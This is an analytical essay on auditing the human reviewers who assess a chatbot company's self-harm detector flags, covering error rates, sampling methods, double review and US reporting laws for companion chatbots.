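In the million-conversation example, the reviewer has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Of the 1,719 conversations this reviewer labels dangerous, 999 (58%) are harmless. Of the 9,171 labeled safe, 180 (2%) are dangerous. If the company treats these labels as the truth, it gets a wrong picture of its detector:

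| | Truth | According to the reviewer's labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flags that are right | 8.3% | 16% |
| Dangerous conversations the detector missed | 100 | 0 |
| Detector's sensitivity | 90% | 100% |

The detector looks even better if its flags influence the reviewer. The influenced reviewer from the earlier example escalates 4,851 of the 10,890 flagged conversations, so 45% of flags would seem to be right, although the detector hasn't changed.

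Labels like these can also make a better detector look worse. Suppose a new detector flags all 1,000 dangerous conversations and nothing else. It would seem to miss 999 of the 1,719 conversations the original reviewer labeled dangerous. The old detector would seem to miss none, since every label came from its own flags. A company that relied on this comparison would keep the old detector.

### How retraining repeats the mistakes

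Random mistakes do less harm in training than in measurement. If a share $q$ of some type of flagged message is dangerous, the reviewer will label a share

$$0.8q + 0.1(1-q) = 0.1 + 0.7q$$

of that type as dangerous. A type with 50% danger gets a dangerous label 45% of the time, and a type with 5% danger gets one 13.5% of the time. The percentages are wrong but the order is right, so a detector with enough examples could still learn which messages are more dangerous.

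Consistent mistakes are worse. Suppose that 150 of the 1,000 dangerous conversations contain jokes. The detector flags 135 of these, but the reviewer takes jokes as a sign of safety and escalates only 35. The company then retrains the detector on the reviewer's labels. Among conversations with jokes, the new version flags only those that resemble the 35 the reviewer escalated.

| Dangerous conversations | Before retraining | After retraining |
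| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed by the detector | 100 | 200 |
| Flagged, then dismissed by the reviewer | 180 | 80 |
| Escalated | 720 | 720 |
| Reviewer's sensitivity on flagged cases | 80% | 90% |

The service catches the same 720 conversations as before, and its reviewer appears to have improved. But 100 dangerous conversations no longer enter the queue. Before retraining, the company could have found them by checking the reviewer's dismissals or teaching the reviewer about jokes. Neither would work now, because no reviewer sees those conversations.

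Needless escalations can also lead to more needless escalations. If reviewers misread a harmless slang phrase as a threat, a detector retrained on their decisions will flag more messages that contain it. The same reviewers will then escalate many of those messages, and the new labels will seem to confirm the first ones.

### What the label means

The best reply to these objections is that the label is a judgment about what response is warranted, not a prediction. *Beyond the Flag* describes its severity labels as "a proxy for the intensity of response it warrants", where "it" is the text of a post. On this view, "dangerous" means that a careful clinician who read the conversation would act. The label isn't wrong because the user is alive and well a month later, just as a doctor isn't wrong to order a scan for chest pain that turns out to be harmless.

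It is sensible to define the correct label as what careful clinicians would do, and this mostly supports the premise that reviewers are right when they agree, because the clinicians' considered agreement is then most of what being right means. They could still all share a prejudice, and a company might want to know what they *should* do, not just what they would do. The argument also assumes that the reviewers are careful clinicians, which OpenAI's job adverts for safety analysts don't require.

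But the reply makes disagreement between reviewers a bigger problem. If the label were a prediction, later events could sometimes show which of two reviewers was right. But if it means that a careful clinician would act, and half of careful clinicians would, no further fact can settle the disagreement. Most of the evidence in *Beyond the Flag* that its labels are reproducible comes from 20 posts, on which three psychiatrists never differed by more than one level on a four-level scale. That is promising, but the labels for the other 496 posts rest on one psychiatrist's judgment.

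The reply also does not help with the remaining premises. A careful clinician would presumably give the same words the same rating whether or not software had highlighted them. The clinician would also want to act on some of the conversations the software did not flag.

The million-conversation example still applies if the 1,000 dangerous conversations are defined as those on which careful clinicians would act. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each case can still miss a fifth of those conversations and wrongly escalate a tenth of the others. A better definition of the right answer would not help the company get that answer from one hurried reviewer.

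### Combining several opinions

**Keeping the disagreement.** If three of five reviewers would escalate a conversation, a company can record "60%" instead of "dangerous". A detector trained on such labels can separate contested cases from clear ones. Jafari and colleagues favor this approach. They argue that averaging the psychiatrists' ratings creates a compromise that none of the psychiatrists believe in. They would also have experts state their clinical philosophy before they start rating, and treat strong disagreement as a reason for more human oversight. However, five people must read each case, and somebody still has to decide whether to send the alert.

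Adjudication by a panel or a senior colleague can settle disagreements. Lyu and colleagues used adjudication for their 94 messages. The two clinicians agreed on all the labels for 41 messages, a rule for which clinician should defer settled 52, and the researchers counted the last one both ways. They repeated their analysis with the second clinician's labels, and one result moved by 9.8 percentage points, but no conclusion reversed. Any company could run the same check by grading its detector against the labels adjudication chose, then against those it rejected.

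Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication can resolve disagreements like those between their psychiatrists. They argue that long discussion may produce conformity and that there may be no correct answer to discover. One of the psychiatrists said, "There's no blood test for a good response." Their doubt seems right for disputes about values, such as whether a chatbot must always say that it is not a professional, but it is too pessimistic for disputes about facts. If one reviewer overlooked a message in which the user said goodbye, a colleague can point to it.

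**Dawid-Skene models.** A majority vote counts every reviewer equally, even if some are much better than others. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate each person's error rates without knowing the right answers. They developed it for patients' recorded answers, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019). For a yes-or-no decision, it works roughly like this:

1. Use the majority's answer as a first guess for each conversation.
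2. Compare each reviewer with those guesses to estimate their sensitivity and specificity.
3. Recalculate the chance that each conversation is dangerous, giving more weight to reviewers who seem more reliable.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose Ana escalates rarely but is usually right when she does, with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 99%. Ben and Carla each have a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 80%. In a queue where 8.3% of cases are dangerous, a conversation that only Ana escalates has a 53% chance of being dangerous. One that Ben and Carla escalate and Ana dismisses has a 29% chance. A majority vote would label the first conversation safe and the second dangerous.

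*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method when annotators make different kinds of errors. It also describes an extension called GLAD, which allows for some cases being harder than others. If $\alpha$ is a reviewer's ability and $\beta$ is how easy the case is, the chance of a correct label is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\beta}}$$

A reviewer with an ability of 2 would be right 88% of the time when $\beta = 1$, but only 55% of the time when $\beta = 0.1$.

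*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) sets out the basic model's key assumption that annotators' answers are independent once the truth is fixed. Reviewers who had the same training and saw the same flag will often break this assumption. If Ben and Carla both think jokes are a sign of safety and Ana doesn't, the model may rate Ana as the unreliable one.

Only later events can reveal a mistake that every reviewer shares, but the reviewers' decisions affect which events a company gets to see. Child-welfare hotlines have the same problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) covers 83,311 reports to the hotline in Allegheny County, and the data showed whether a child had to leave home within two years only if a worker had sent the report for investigation.

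The outcome can also be too narrow. A model that predicts only whether a child will be removed from home may overlook families who need help but can safely stay together. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore trained their model on workers' decisions in cases where the workers seemed consistent, and on outcomes in the other cases. This made the model more precise for families whose risk the outcome didn't fully capture. An AI company could combine reviewers' decisions and outcomes in a similar way, but it would first have to learn what happened to its users, and it would still be assuming that consistent reviewers are right.

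Most companies would probably do best to have several people independently judge a modest set of cases and to keep their original answers. Adjudication can correct factual mistakes, and the labels can record any disagreement that remains.

### Requiring two reviewers or accepting either

A company can also use two reviewers for live decisions. Suppose each has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and they make their mistakes independently.

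| Rule | Dangerous cases escalated | Harmless cases escalated | Escalations that are truly dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both must say yes | 576 of 900 | 100 of 9,990 | 85% |
| One reviewer decides | 720 of 900 | 999 of 9,990 | 42% |
| Either can say yes | 864 of 900 | 1,898 of 9,990 | 31% |

The reviewers disagree on 288 dangerous cases and 1,798 harmless ones. Escalating all of them means about 6.2 needless alerts for each extra dangerous case caught. A company should escalate when either reviewer says yes if it would accept more than 6.2 needless alerts to avoid one missed case, and require both to say yes if it would accept fewer.

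One reviewer is never the best choice on these numbers, because letting one person decide amounts to escalating a random half of the split cases. It does save time, since a second reading of the whole queue would take another 900 hours. If escalation requires two votes, the second reviewer only needs to read the 1,719 cases that the first one escalated, which takes about 143 hours. If one vote is enough to escalate, the second reviewer only needs to read the 9,171 cases that the first one dismissed, which takes about 764 hours. Both shortcuts make the reviews less independent, because the second reviewer can work out what the first one decided.

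Independence also fails when reviewers have the same blind spot. Suppose both reviewers discount jokes as evidence of danger, like the reviewer in the retraining example, but are otherwise independent. Accepting either vote would then catch about 818 dangerous cases instead of 864, so the second reviewer would add 98 rather than 144. If the two always made the same mistakes, the second would add nothing. A company should measure how often its reviewers miss the same cases before it pays for two, and it may gain more from pairing people with different backgrounds than from pairing two who trained together.

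### Matching the response to the doubt

With two reviewers, a company doesn't have to treat every case as a yes or a no. It can choose a response to suit each level of agreement:

| Reviewers' decisions | Cases | Truly dangerous | Possible response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both escalate | 676 | 85% | Contact emergency services |
| They disagree | 2,086 | 14% | Message a trusted contact |
| Both dismiss | 8,128 | 0.4% | Offer support in the chat |

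Milder responses do less harm when they are unnecessary, so their thresholds can be lower. A company that would accept one unnecessary police visit to avoid one missed case has a threshold of 50% for police visits. If it would accept nine unnecessary messages to a trusted contact to avoid one missed case, its threshold for those messages is 10%. If it would show 300 people a crisis line's number to reach one who needs it, the threshold is about 0.3%, and even the people whose cases both reviewers dismissed should be shown the number.

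Social media companies have worked similarly for years. Meta's *Suicide prevention* explains that trained staff may connect someone whose post has been reported with support resources, and that the company alerts emergency services when it thinks harm is imminent. Card wrote that by September 2018, Facebook had worked with first responders on more than 1,000 wellness checks after its software detected a post.

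Agreement between reviewers shouldn't be the only guide, because it doesn't measure severity. Two reviewers can both be certain that a user is in mild distress. *Beyond the Flag* also labels severity, which affects the response needed. Passive thoughts of death call for a conversation and a safety plan, a specific plan calls for prompt evaluation, and an attempt is an emergency. A flag that marks only whether risk is present can't make these distinctions. In that study, OpenAI's moderation tool separated the two lower severity levels from the two upper ones well, but it put too many posts in the most severe category.

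Even mild responses have drawbacks. Lyu and colleagues built a safety filter that defaulted to the more dangerous answer whenever it couldn't establish a fact. After they revised its rules and questions, it blocked 16% of replies to a set of borderline but mostly harmless health prompts, up from 6%, and much of the increase came from this default. The clinicians saw these figures and still kept the default. Jafari and colleagues point out that excessive escalation may do the most harm to people with little access to professional care, if it ends a conversation that was helping them.

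A mild response can also be too weak. A crisis line number may do little for someone who has already decided to act tonight, so a company that sends it to everyone still needs reviewers who can recognize the few cases that need a stronger response.

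## How to audit reviewers

Disagreement, error, bias and drift need different tests, and a team can pass one test while failing another. A company could look for all four with these checks:

| Check | Fault it can detect | Fault it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blind double review | Disagreement between reviewers | Mistakes both reviewers make |
| Seeded cases (hidden test cases with agreed answers) | Missed danger and false alarms | Mistakes on kinds of cases that nobody thought to include |
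| Repeated cases | Inconsistency and drift | Mistakes a reviewer makes every time |
| Paired cases that differ in one personal detail | Bias linked to that detail | Bias linked to any other detail |
| Samples of dismissed and unflagged conversations | Real cases that reviewers or the detector missed | Danger that the conversation doesn't show |
| Control charts of escalation rates | Sudden changes in how often people escalate | Errors that leave the rate unchanged |
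| Follow-up of alerts | Needless, late or harmful alerts | Dangerous cases nobody escalated |

### Second opinions

In many European breast-screening programs, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third reader or a discussion settles any disagreement. Social media companies often recheck a sample of their moderators' decisions. A review team could similarly give 500 random flags to a second reviewer, who should not know that anyone has already judged them.

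Suppose two reviewers each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, like the one in the million-conversation example, and make their mistakes independently. On 500 flags, they would both escalate about 31, both dismiss about 373 and disagree on about 96. This is a disagreement rate of 19%, with a margin of error of about 3.4 points. The second readings would take 42 hours.

Double review would count shared mistakes as agreement. Across the full queue, these two reviewers would both miss 36 of the 900 dangerous cases, and more if they tended to miss the same kinds of cases.

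The second reading should happen on the same day as the first, so that the company may still have time to act if the second reviewer sees a danger that the first one missed.

### Test cases in the queue

Airport security software creates a form of seeded case by adding images of fictional threats to X-rays of real bags. Since the company already has an agreed answer to each test case, it can measure reviewers' accuracy directly.

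To estimate a sensitivity of about $p$ with a margin of error of $d$, at 95% confidence, the company needs roughly

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

dangerous test cases. For a sensitivity of 80% and a margin of 5 points, that is 246 cases, or about 20 hours of reading. Halving the margin would take nearly 1,000. If the company wants an 80% chance of noticing that sensitivity has fallen from 80% in January to 70% in June, it needs about 290 cases in each month.

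Those are totals for a whole team. A single reviewer might get 20 dangerous test cases in a few months and catch 16 of them. That reviewer's true sensitivity could be anywhere from 56% to 94%, so a manager shouldn't praise or discipline anyone based on that result.

Giving every reviewer the same few cases saves work but provides less information than the number of answers suggests. If 13 reviewers each judge the same 20 cases, the company gets 260 answers, but a confusing case will lead several reviewers to make mistakes. With a correlation of 0.2 between answers to the same case, the 260 answers provide only as much information as about 76 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 5 points to 9.

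The company also needs harmless test cases, because otherwise a reviewer who escalated everything would get a perfect score. Estimating a specificity of 90% to within 5 points would take 139 harmless cases. But a difference of 5 points means about 500 false alerts in the example queue, so a margin of 2 points would be more useful. That would take 865 cases.

Reviewers may learn to spot the tests, which would inflate their scores. If a reviewer with a true sensitivity of 70% recognizes 30% of the dangerous test cases and always gets those right, the reviewer will score 79%. Test cases are harder to recognize if the company adapts them from real conversations, gives each account a believable history and retires them after a few months. The company can check whether this works by occasionally asking reviewers to guess which cases were tests. Somebody must also intercept any alert that a test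 case triggers before it reaches a real parent or police force.

### Who decides the right answers

The company could have five experts judge each proposed test case separately before they discuss it. If all five agree, their answer is a reasonable basis for scoring reviewers, although it's weaker evidence of a wider consensus than it looks. If 80% of all qualified experts would escalate a case, five experts picked at random would all escalate it 33% of the time.

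If the experts split over a fact, such as a message that one of them overlooked, discussion can settle it.

Other splits are about values. Imagine a 17-year-old who passively wishes to be dead, has no plan, and begs the chatbot not to tell anyone. Two psychologists could agree on every fact and on the level of risk but still disagree about alerting a parent. The executive responsible for the alert policy should hear from clinicians and from people who have been the subject of an alert or received one, then choose the answer and record the reasons. The head of the review team shouldn't choose, because the answers determine how good that team looks.

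A contested case shouldn't count for or against a reviewer until someone has settled the policy, but it is still useful for comparing the team with the panel. If three of the five experts would escalate a case and only 20% of reviewers do, the reviewers probably require more evidence than the experts do.

Leaving out contested cases makes the test easier than the real queue, so a score of 80% on clear cases probably overstates how well reviewers do at work. Mistakes in the official answers make reviewers look worse than they are. If a tenth of the test cases labeled dangerous are really harmless, a reviewer who catches 80% of dangerous cases and correctly clears 90% of harmless ones will appear to catch only 73% of the dangerous cases.

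### Repeated and paired cases

To test consistency, a company can show reviewers some of the cases they decided a month or two earlier. Suppose a reviewer sees 100 of these cases and changes the decision on 20. If 10 changed in each direction, the reviewer is inconsistent, but their standard hasn't drifted. If 17 changed from "escalate" to "dismiss" and only 3 changed the other way, the standard has almost certainly drifted, because chance would produce a split that uneven about once in 400 tries.

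This only works if the old cases are a random sample. If a company instead picks 50 that the reviewer escalated and 50 that the reviewer dismissed, the reviewer can seem to have drifted toward dismissal without any real change. Most of the escalated cases were false alarms that the reviewer had misjudged, and many of those mistakes won't happen twice. If the second reading were independent of the first, about 30 of the 50 escalations would become dismissals, while only about 6 of the 50 dismissals would become escalations.

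Paired cases test for bias. The company writes two versions of a conversation that differ in one detail, such as the user's gender or dialect, and shows each reviewer only one version. If reviewers escalate one version 80% of the time and the other 70%, the company needs about 290 judgments of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Conversations that divide reviewers work better, because nearly everyone escalates an explicit plan whoever wrote it. When reviewers are divided, escalation rates are closer to 50%, and detecting a 10-point gap takes about 390 judgments of each version.

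A gap shows that the detail affected the decision, but the company still has to decide whether that effect is justified. Treating a 13-year-old differently from a 30-year-old may be sensible, but treating "finna" differently from "about to" is much harder to defend.

### Dismissed cases

Test cases are artificial, so the company should also look for real mistakes among the flags its reviewers dismissed. In the example, the reviewer dismisses 9,171 flags, of which 180 are dangerous. A random sample of 500 dismissed flags should contain about 10 dangerous ones.

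If the auditors find exactly 10 missed cases, the reviewer probably missed between about 90 and 335 among all the dismissals. The reviewer correctly escalated 720 cases, so their sensitivity is probably between 68% and 89%. That range is wide for 42 hours of work, but it comes from real conversations that nobody could recognize as a test.

The second reading has to be more careful than the first. If the auditors were only as accurate as the original reviewer, they would object to 8 of the 10 dangerous cases among the 500 dismissals, and to 49 harmless ones. A company that counted all 57 objections as mistakes would think its reviewers had missed nearly six times as many dangerous cases as they did. A panel should therefore read the 57 before anyone counts them as mistakes, although it would still not see the two dangerous cases the auditors missed.

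This sample also helps check the test cases. If reviewers catch 90% of the dangerous test cases but their estimated sensitivity from the sampled dismissals is 70%, the test cases are probably too easy or too easy to recognize as tests.

### Conversations nobody flagged

Finding the dangerous conversations that the detector missed takes much more work. In the example, only 100 of the 989,110 unflagged conversations are dangerous. A random sample of 3,000 would take 250 hours to read and would have a 74% chance of containing none of the 100.

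Finding no misses wouldn't be very reassuring either. If a sample of $n$ cases contains none, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (at 95% confidence). For a sample of 3,000 conversations, that's 1 in 1,000, or nearly 1,000 missed cases overall. So even if a detector catches 90% of dangerous conversations, the company couldn't rule out that it catches only 48%. To expect 10 misses in a random sample, the company would have to read about 99,000 conversations.

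It can find more misses by reading more conversations that the detector scored just below its threshold. Suppose the 10,000 conversations nearest the threshold contain 60 of the 100 misses:

| Detector's score | Conversations | Truly dangerous | Number read | Expected finds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 60 | 1,500 | 9 |
| Lower | 979,110 | 40 | 1,500 | 0.06 |

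The same 3,000 readings now turn up about nine dangerous conversations instead of probably none. To estimate the total, the company has to weight each group by its size. If group $h$ contains $N_h$ conversations and the auditors find $x_h$ dangerous ones among the $n_h$ they read,

$$\text{estimated misses} = \sum_h N_h \, \frac{x_h}{n_h}$$

Nine finds near the threshold give $10{,}000 \times 9/1{,}500 = 60$. Without the weights, 9 out of 3,000 would suggest almost 3,000 misses.

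The second row is the weak point. Finding one miss there would add 653 to the estimate, while finding none would still leave room for nearly 2,000 misses, twice as many as under the simple random sample. Reading conversations near the threshold is a good way to find examples to learn from, but it can't show that the low-scoring ones are safe. A joke about canceling the dentist could be a sign of risk and still get a very low score. The company could use a second, different detector to choose some of the low-scoring conversations, as Slingshot AI did with its chatbot.

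### Charting escalation rates

A control chart plots a rate over time between two limits that chance alone would rarely cross. If the usual escalation rate is $\bar p$ and a reviewer judges $n$ flags a week, the customary limits are

$$\bar p \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{n}}$$

For a rate of 16% and 300 flags a week, the limits are 9.7% and 22.3%. A reviewer whose true rate dropped to 10% would fall below the lower limit in about 40% of weeks, so the change would probably take a few weeks to appear on the chart. For a team that judges 3,000 flags a week, the limits narrow to 14% and 18%, and the same drop would appear immediately.

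These charts take little extra work because they use decisions the company already has. They also raise some false alarms. With 40 reviewers, one will cross a limit by chance roughly every nine weeks.

A crossed limit is a reason to investigate, because either the reviewers' standards or the mix of cases may have changed. The chart also won't show a problem if a reviewer starts to dismiss another 50 dangerous cases and escalate another 50 harmless ones, because the rate stays the same. If the company recalculates the usual rate every month, the limits will move with any slow drift, so it should keep the original baseline until it deliberately changes its policy.

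### Following up alerts

A few days after an alert, the company could ask the parent or trusted contact whether the user was in danger, whether the alert arrived in time and whether it made things worse. It should also ask the user, because a parent may be grateful for an alert even if it left the teenager no longer willing to talk to anyone.

The people who reply won't be typical. In the example, 720 of the 1,719 alerts, or 42%, are correct. If 60% of the recipients of correct alerts reply and 40% of the others do, correct alerts will make up 52% of the replies. The company should publish the response rate with the result.

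Checking alerts can reveal only false alarms, so the company also has to learn about harm that followed a dismissal. Mississippi DMH's *Provider Bulletin PR0169* (2025) already requires something similar of the state's 988 crisis centers, which must have protocols for identifying and reviewing suicide attempts, suicide deaths and overdoses that come to light within seven days of a contact. The requirement covers people the counselor thought were safe.

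To limit hindsight bias, anyone investigating a conversation that led to harm should rate it alongside similar ones that led to no known harm, before learning how each ended.

### How crisis lines check their counselors

At the US Veterans Crisis Line, "silent monitors" evaluate live or recorded conversations and work with staff on the ones that went badly. Staff also review the conversation if a veteran dies by suicide after getting help from the line, according to the US Government Accountability Office. The 988 Lifeline's safety policy says that centers should review certain conversations, ideally within 72 hours, and include the counselor where possible. Anyone who reviews conversations for quality must pass the same core training as the counselors.

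Silent monitoring is good at showing whether a counselor asked about suicide, but worse at showing whether the counselor judged the answer correctly, because the monitor also has to guess how much danger the caller was in.

Other rules barely touch on judgment. The "Quality Assurance" section of the network's minimum standards (988 Lifeline, 2025) bans answering services, automated menus and untrained staff taking calls. New Jersey DMHAS's *Annex A Program Commitments 988 Lifeline Centers* (2026) sets a target of answering 90% of calls, chats and texts, and a benchmark of referring 1–2% of calls to mobile crisis teams. A center that takes 10,000 calls a year could meet that benchmark by referring 150 of the wrong callers. An AI company that gave its reviewers a target escalation rate would have the same problem.

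The depression trials described earlier offer some evidence that checking people's work and giving feedback improves it, but they had no unmonitored comparison group, and scoring an interview is different from deciding whether to wake a parent. AI companies could test quite easily whether feedback helps their own reviewers by giving a random half of them feedback on test cases.

### Privacy and reviewers' welfare

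An audit of dismissals mostly exposes conversations that someone at the company has already read. An audit of unflagged conversations is harder to justify, because 3,000 people lose some privacy and the auditors may well find nothing. The company should tell users about this audit, remove names and contact details, restrict who can read the sample, and delete the copies afterward. It could instead sample only volunteers' conversations, but volunteers may write about different things than other users.

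Auditors should also sample recent conversations and decide in advance what to do if they find someone in danger. Otherwise, they may discover a goodbye message a month after it was sent, when it could be too late to help.

The audit would expose reviewers to more distressing material. Adding 246 dangerous test cases to the example queue would raise the share of dangerous cases from 8.3% to about 10%. With the smaller sample sizes above, all the checks that involve reading flagged or test cases would take about 170 hours, or a fifth of the time it takes to read the queue. If the company doesn't add staff to cover those hours, the extra work could cause the fatigue that the audit is meant to detect.

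Reviewers should know that test cases exist and how managers use the results. CrisisCrowd's *Study Report* on its survey of crisis counselors recommends asking each counselor which conversations they find hardest and coaching them live during those, rather than relying only on listening in at random. Counselors who could easily reach a supervisor also tended to feel that their center helped them cope with the strain of the work. The survey's participants chose to take part, but the advice suits small audits, because twenty test cases are enough to start a useful conversation with a reviewer but too few to grade one.

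### What OpenAI has disclosed

On October 30, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 law enforcement referrals between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the announcement gave no figure for any earlier quarter and no breakdown by country, type of threat or outcome. OpenAI has about a billion weekly users, so it made about one referral for every five million of them. That could be far too few or far too many, depending on how many conversations were dangerous and how many referrals were right.

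OpenAI wrote that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports. One concerned a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. He was released with an electronic bracelet on August 13 after 54 days in custody, so he must have been arrested around June 20, and his referral wasn't one of the 200. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies.

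The case also shows why following up referrals is hard, since neither an arrest nor a release proves whether the referral was right. Still, 200 cases are enough for a panel to make a useful estimate of how many referrals met the company's criteria. If the panel found that half did, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, covering July to December 2026, should appear early in 2027. According to Rijo, the report will cover how the company detects, investigates and responds to violence and other safety problems, with anonymized examples and "relevant data". OpenAI hasn't listed the figures it will publish. The company says the report will also address how effective its safeguards are, which would be hard to show without some measure of its reviewers' mistakes.

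OpenAI's existing disclosures are mostly counts. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency government requests for user data and 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation in the first half of 2026. OpenAI also lets users appeal enforcement decisions such as bans. Appeals help catch needless bans, but not cases that reviewers wrongly dismissed, because nobody appeals a dismissal.

OpenAI could publish a document about its self-harm detector and the people who check it, similar to the model card it released in November for software that detects images of child sexual abuse (OpenAI, 2026). A model card describes how a model works and performs, and this one has sections on the software's precision (its positive predictive value) and its performance across demographic groups. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) write in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child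 Safety* that such openness is rare in child safety, where platforms have relied on a few opaque detectors.

### What the law requires companies to report

None of the main American reporting laws on chatbots and suicide requires a company to publish how accurate its reviewers are. About a dozen states had passed laws on companion chatbots by mid-2026, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*. California's early law influenced others.

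The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027. They must state how many times they referred users to a crisis service and describe their protocols for handling suicidal thoughts. The count covers notices that send users to a hotline or crisis text line, and a chatbot can show these without human review. The count could rise because more users are in crisis, the company has more users, or its software has become more sensitive.

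SB 243 also says that the reports must include "only the information listed", so a company can't include its reviewers' error rates in them, though it can publish those rates elsewhere. According to the California Legislature's analysis of an earlier version of the bill, that version would have required companies to count how often they detected suicidal thoughts and to submit to regular independent audits, but the final law includes neither requirement.

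Oregon and Washington have companion chatbot laws that take effect on January 1, 2027. Both require companies to publish details of their protocols and information about crisis referrals, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Oregon's law also requires "evidence-based methods" for detecting suicidal thoughts. That requirement applies to the detector, so a company could meet it with excellent software and careless reviewers.

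California's second law, SB 1119 or Adam's Law, has more potential. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2026, and most of its duties begin in July 2027. It covers children who use companion chatbots, and Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect the law's definition of these chatbots to include some general-purpose ones. If a company determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. The law doesn't require a person to make this determination.

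Large companies must also get an independent audit by January 2029 and every two years after that. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the auditor must describe the company's safety measures and the tests it ran of whether they work. An auditor could reasonably ask for reviewers' sensitivity as part of this, but the company is not required to have measured it.

The record-keeping rules could make such an audit harder. A company must keep conversations that indicate a risk of self-harm for at least three years if it has sent an alert, or if it knows that the child died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. It does not have to keep most of the conversations its reviewers dismissed. An auditor in 2029 might therefore find a full record of the escalations but very little evidence of what the reviewers missed. Companies must also let outsiders report incidents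 to them, which would help because families could report harm the company never detected.

### An independent auditor

The Veterans Crisis Line shows why outside auditors are useful. According to the record of a U.S. House hearing, GAO found in 2016 that the line was not monitoring the quality of its text service. In 2025, GAO reported that the line had withdrawn its procedure for telling people when its own actions or failures had put them at significant risk, and had not replaced it. The line might have admitted these problems without an audit, but it had little reason to publicize them.

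Under Adam's Law, an auditor can't have a financial interest in the company, and the company can't make payment depend on the results. These detailed rules apply only if a separate bill, AB 1405, doesn't take effect by January 2027. The company still pays the auditor, and it may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. Those restrictions are reasonable when the auditor is reviewing private conversations about suicide, as long as the auditor can take the counts off-site.

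The public will see much less than the auditor does. The company only has to post a high-level summary of the audit, and copies of the full report that go to the attorney general are confidential. A company could meet these requirements without publishing any error rates.

In an audit of reviewers, control over the samples matters at least as much as money. The auditor should draw the random samples and keep the answers to the test cases. If the company chooses which dismissals to hand over, it can choose good ones. The auditor should also be free to publish the main figures without the company's approval. Clinicians and former crisis counselors would be good members of an audit team, because an independent auditor with no experience of these conversations might still misjudge them.

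### Figures to publish

A company could publish the following every six months without revealing anything about a particular user:

- The number of flags, escalations and alerts, with separate totals for self-harm and violence, and the typical time from flag to alert.
- The full table of counts from blind double reviews, including how often both reviewers escalated.
- Sensitivity and specificity on test cases, with the number of cases, the margin of error and separate results for each major language and for teenagers. Contested cases should have their own line.
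- The estimated number of dangerous cases among dismissed flags and among unflagged conversations, with the sample sizes and the range of uncertainty.
- The share of alerts that recipients considered justified, the response rate, and the number of known deaths or serious injuries that followed a dismissal.
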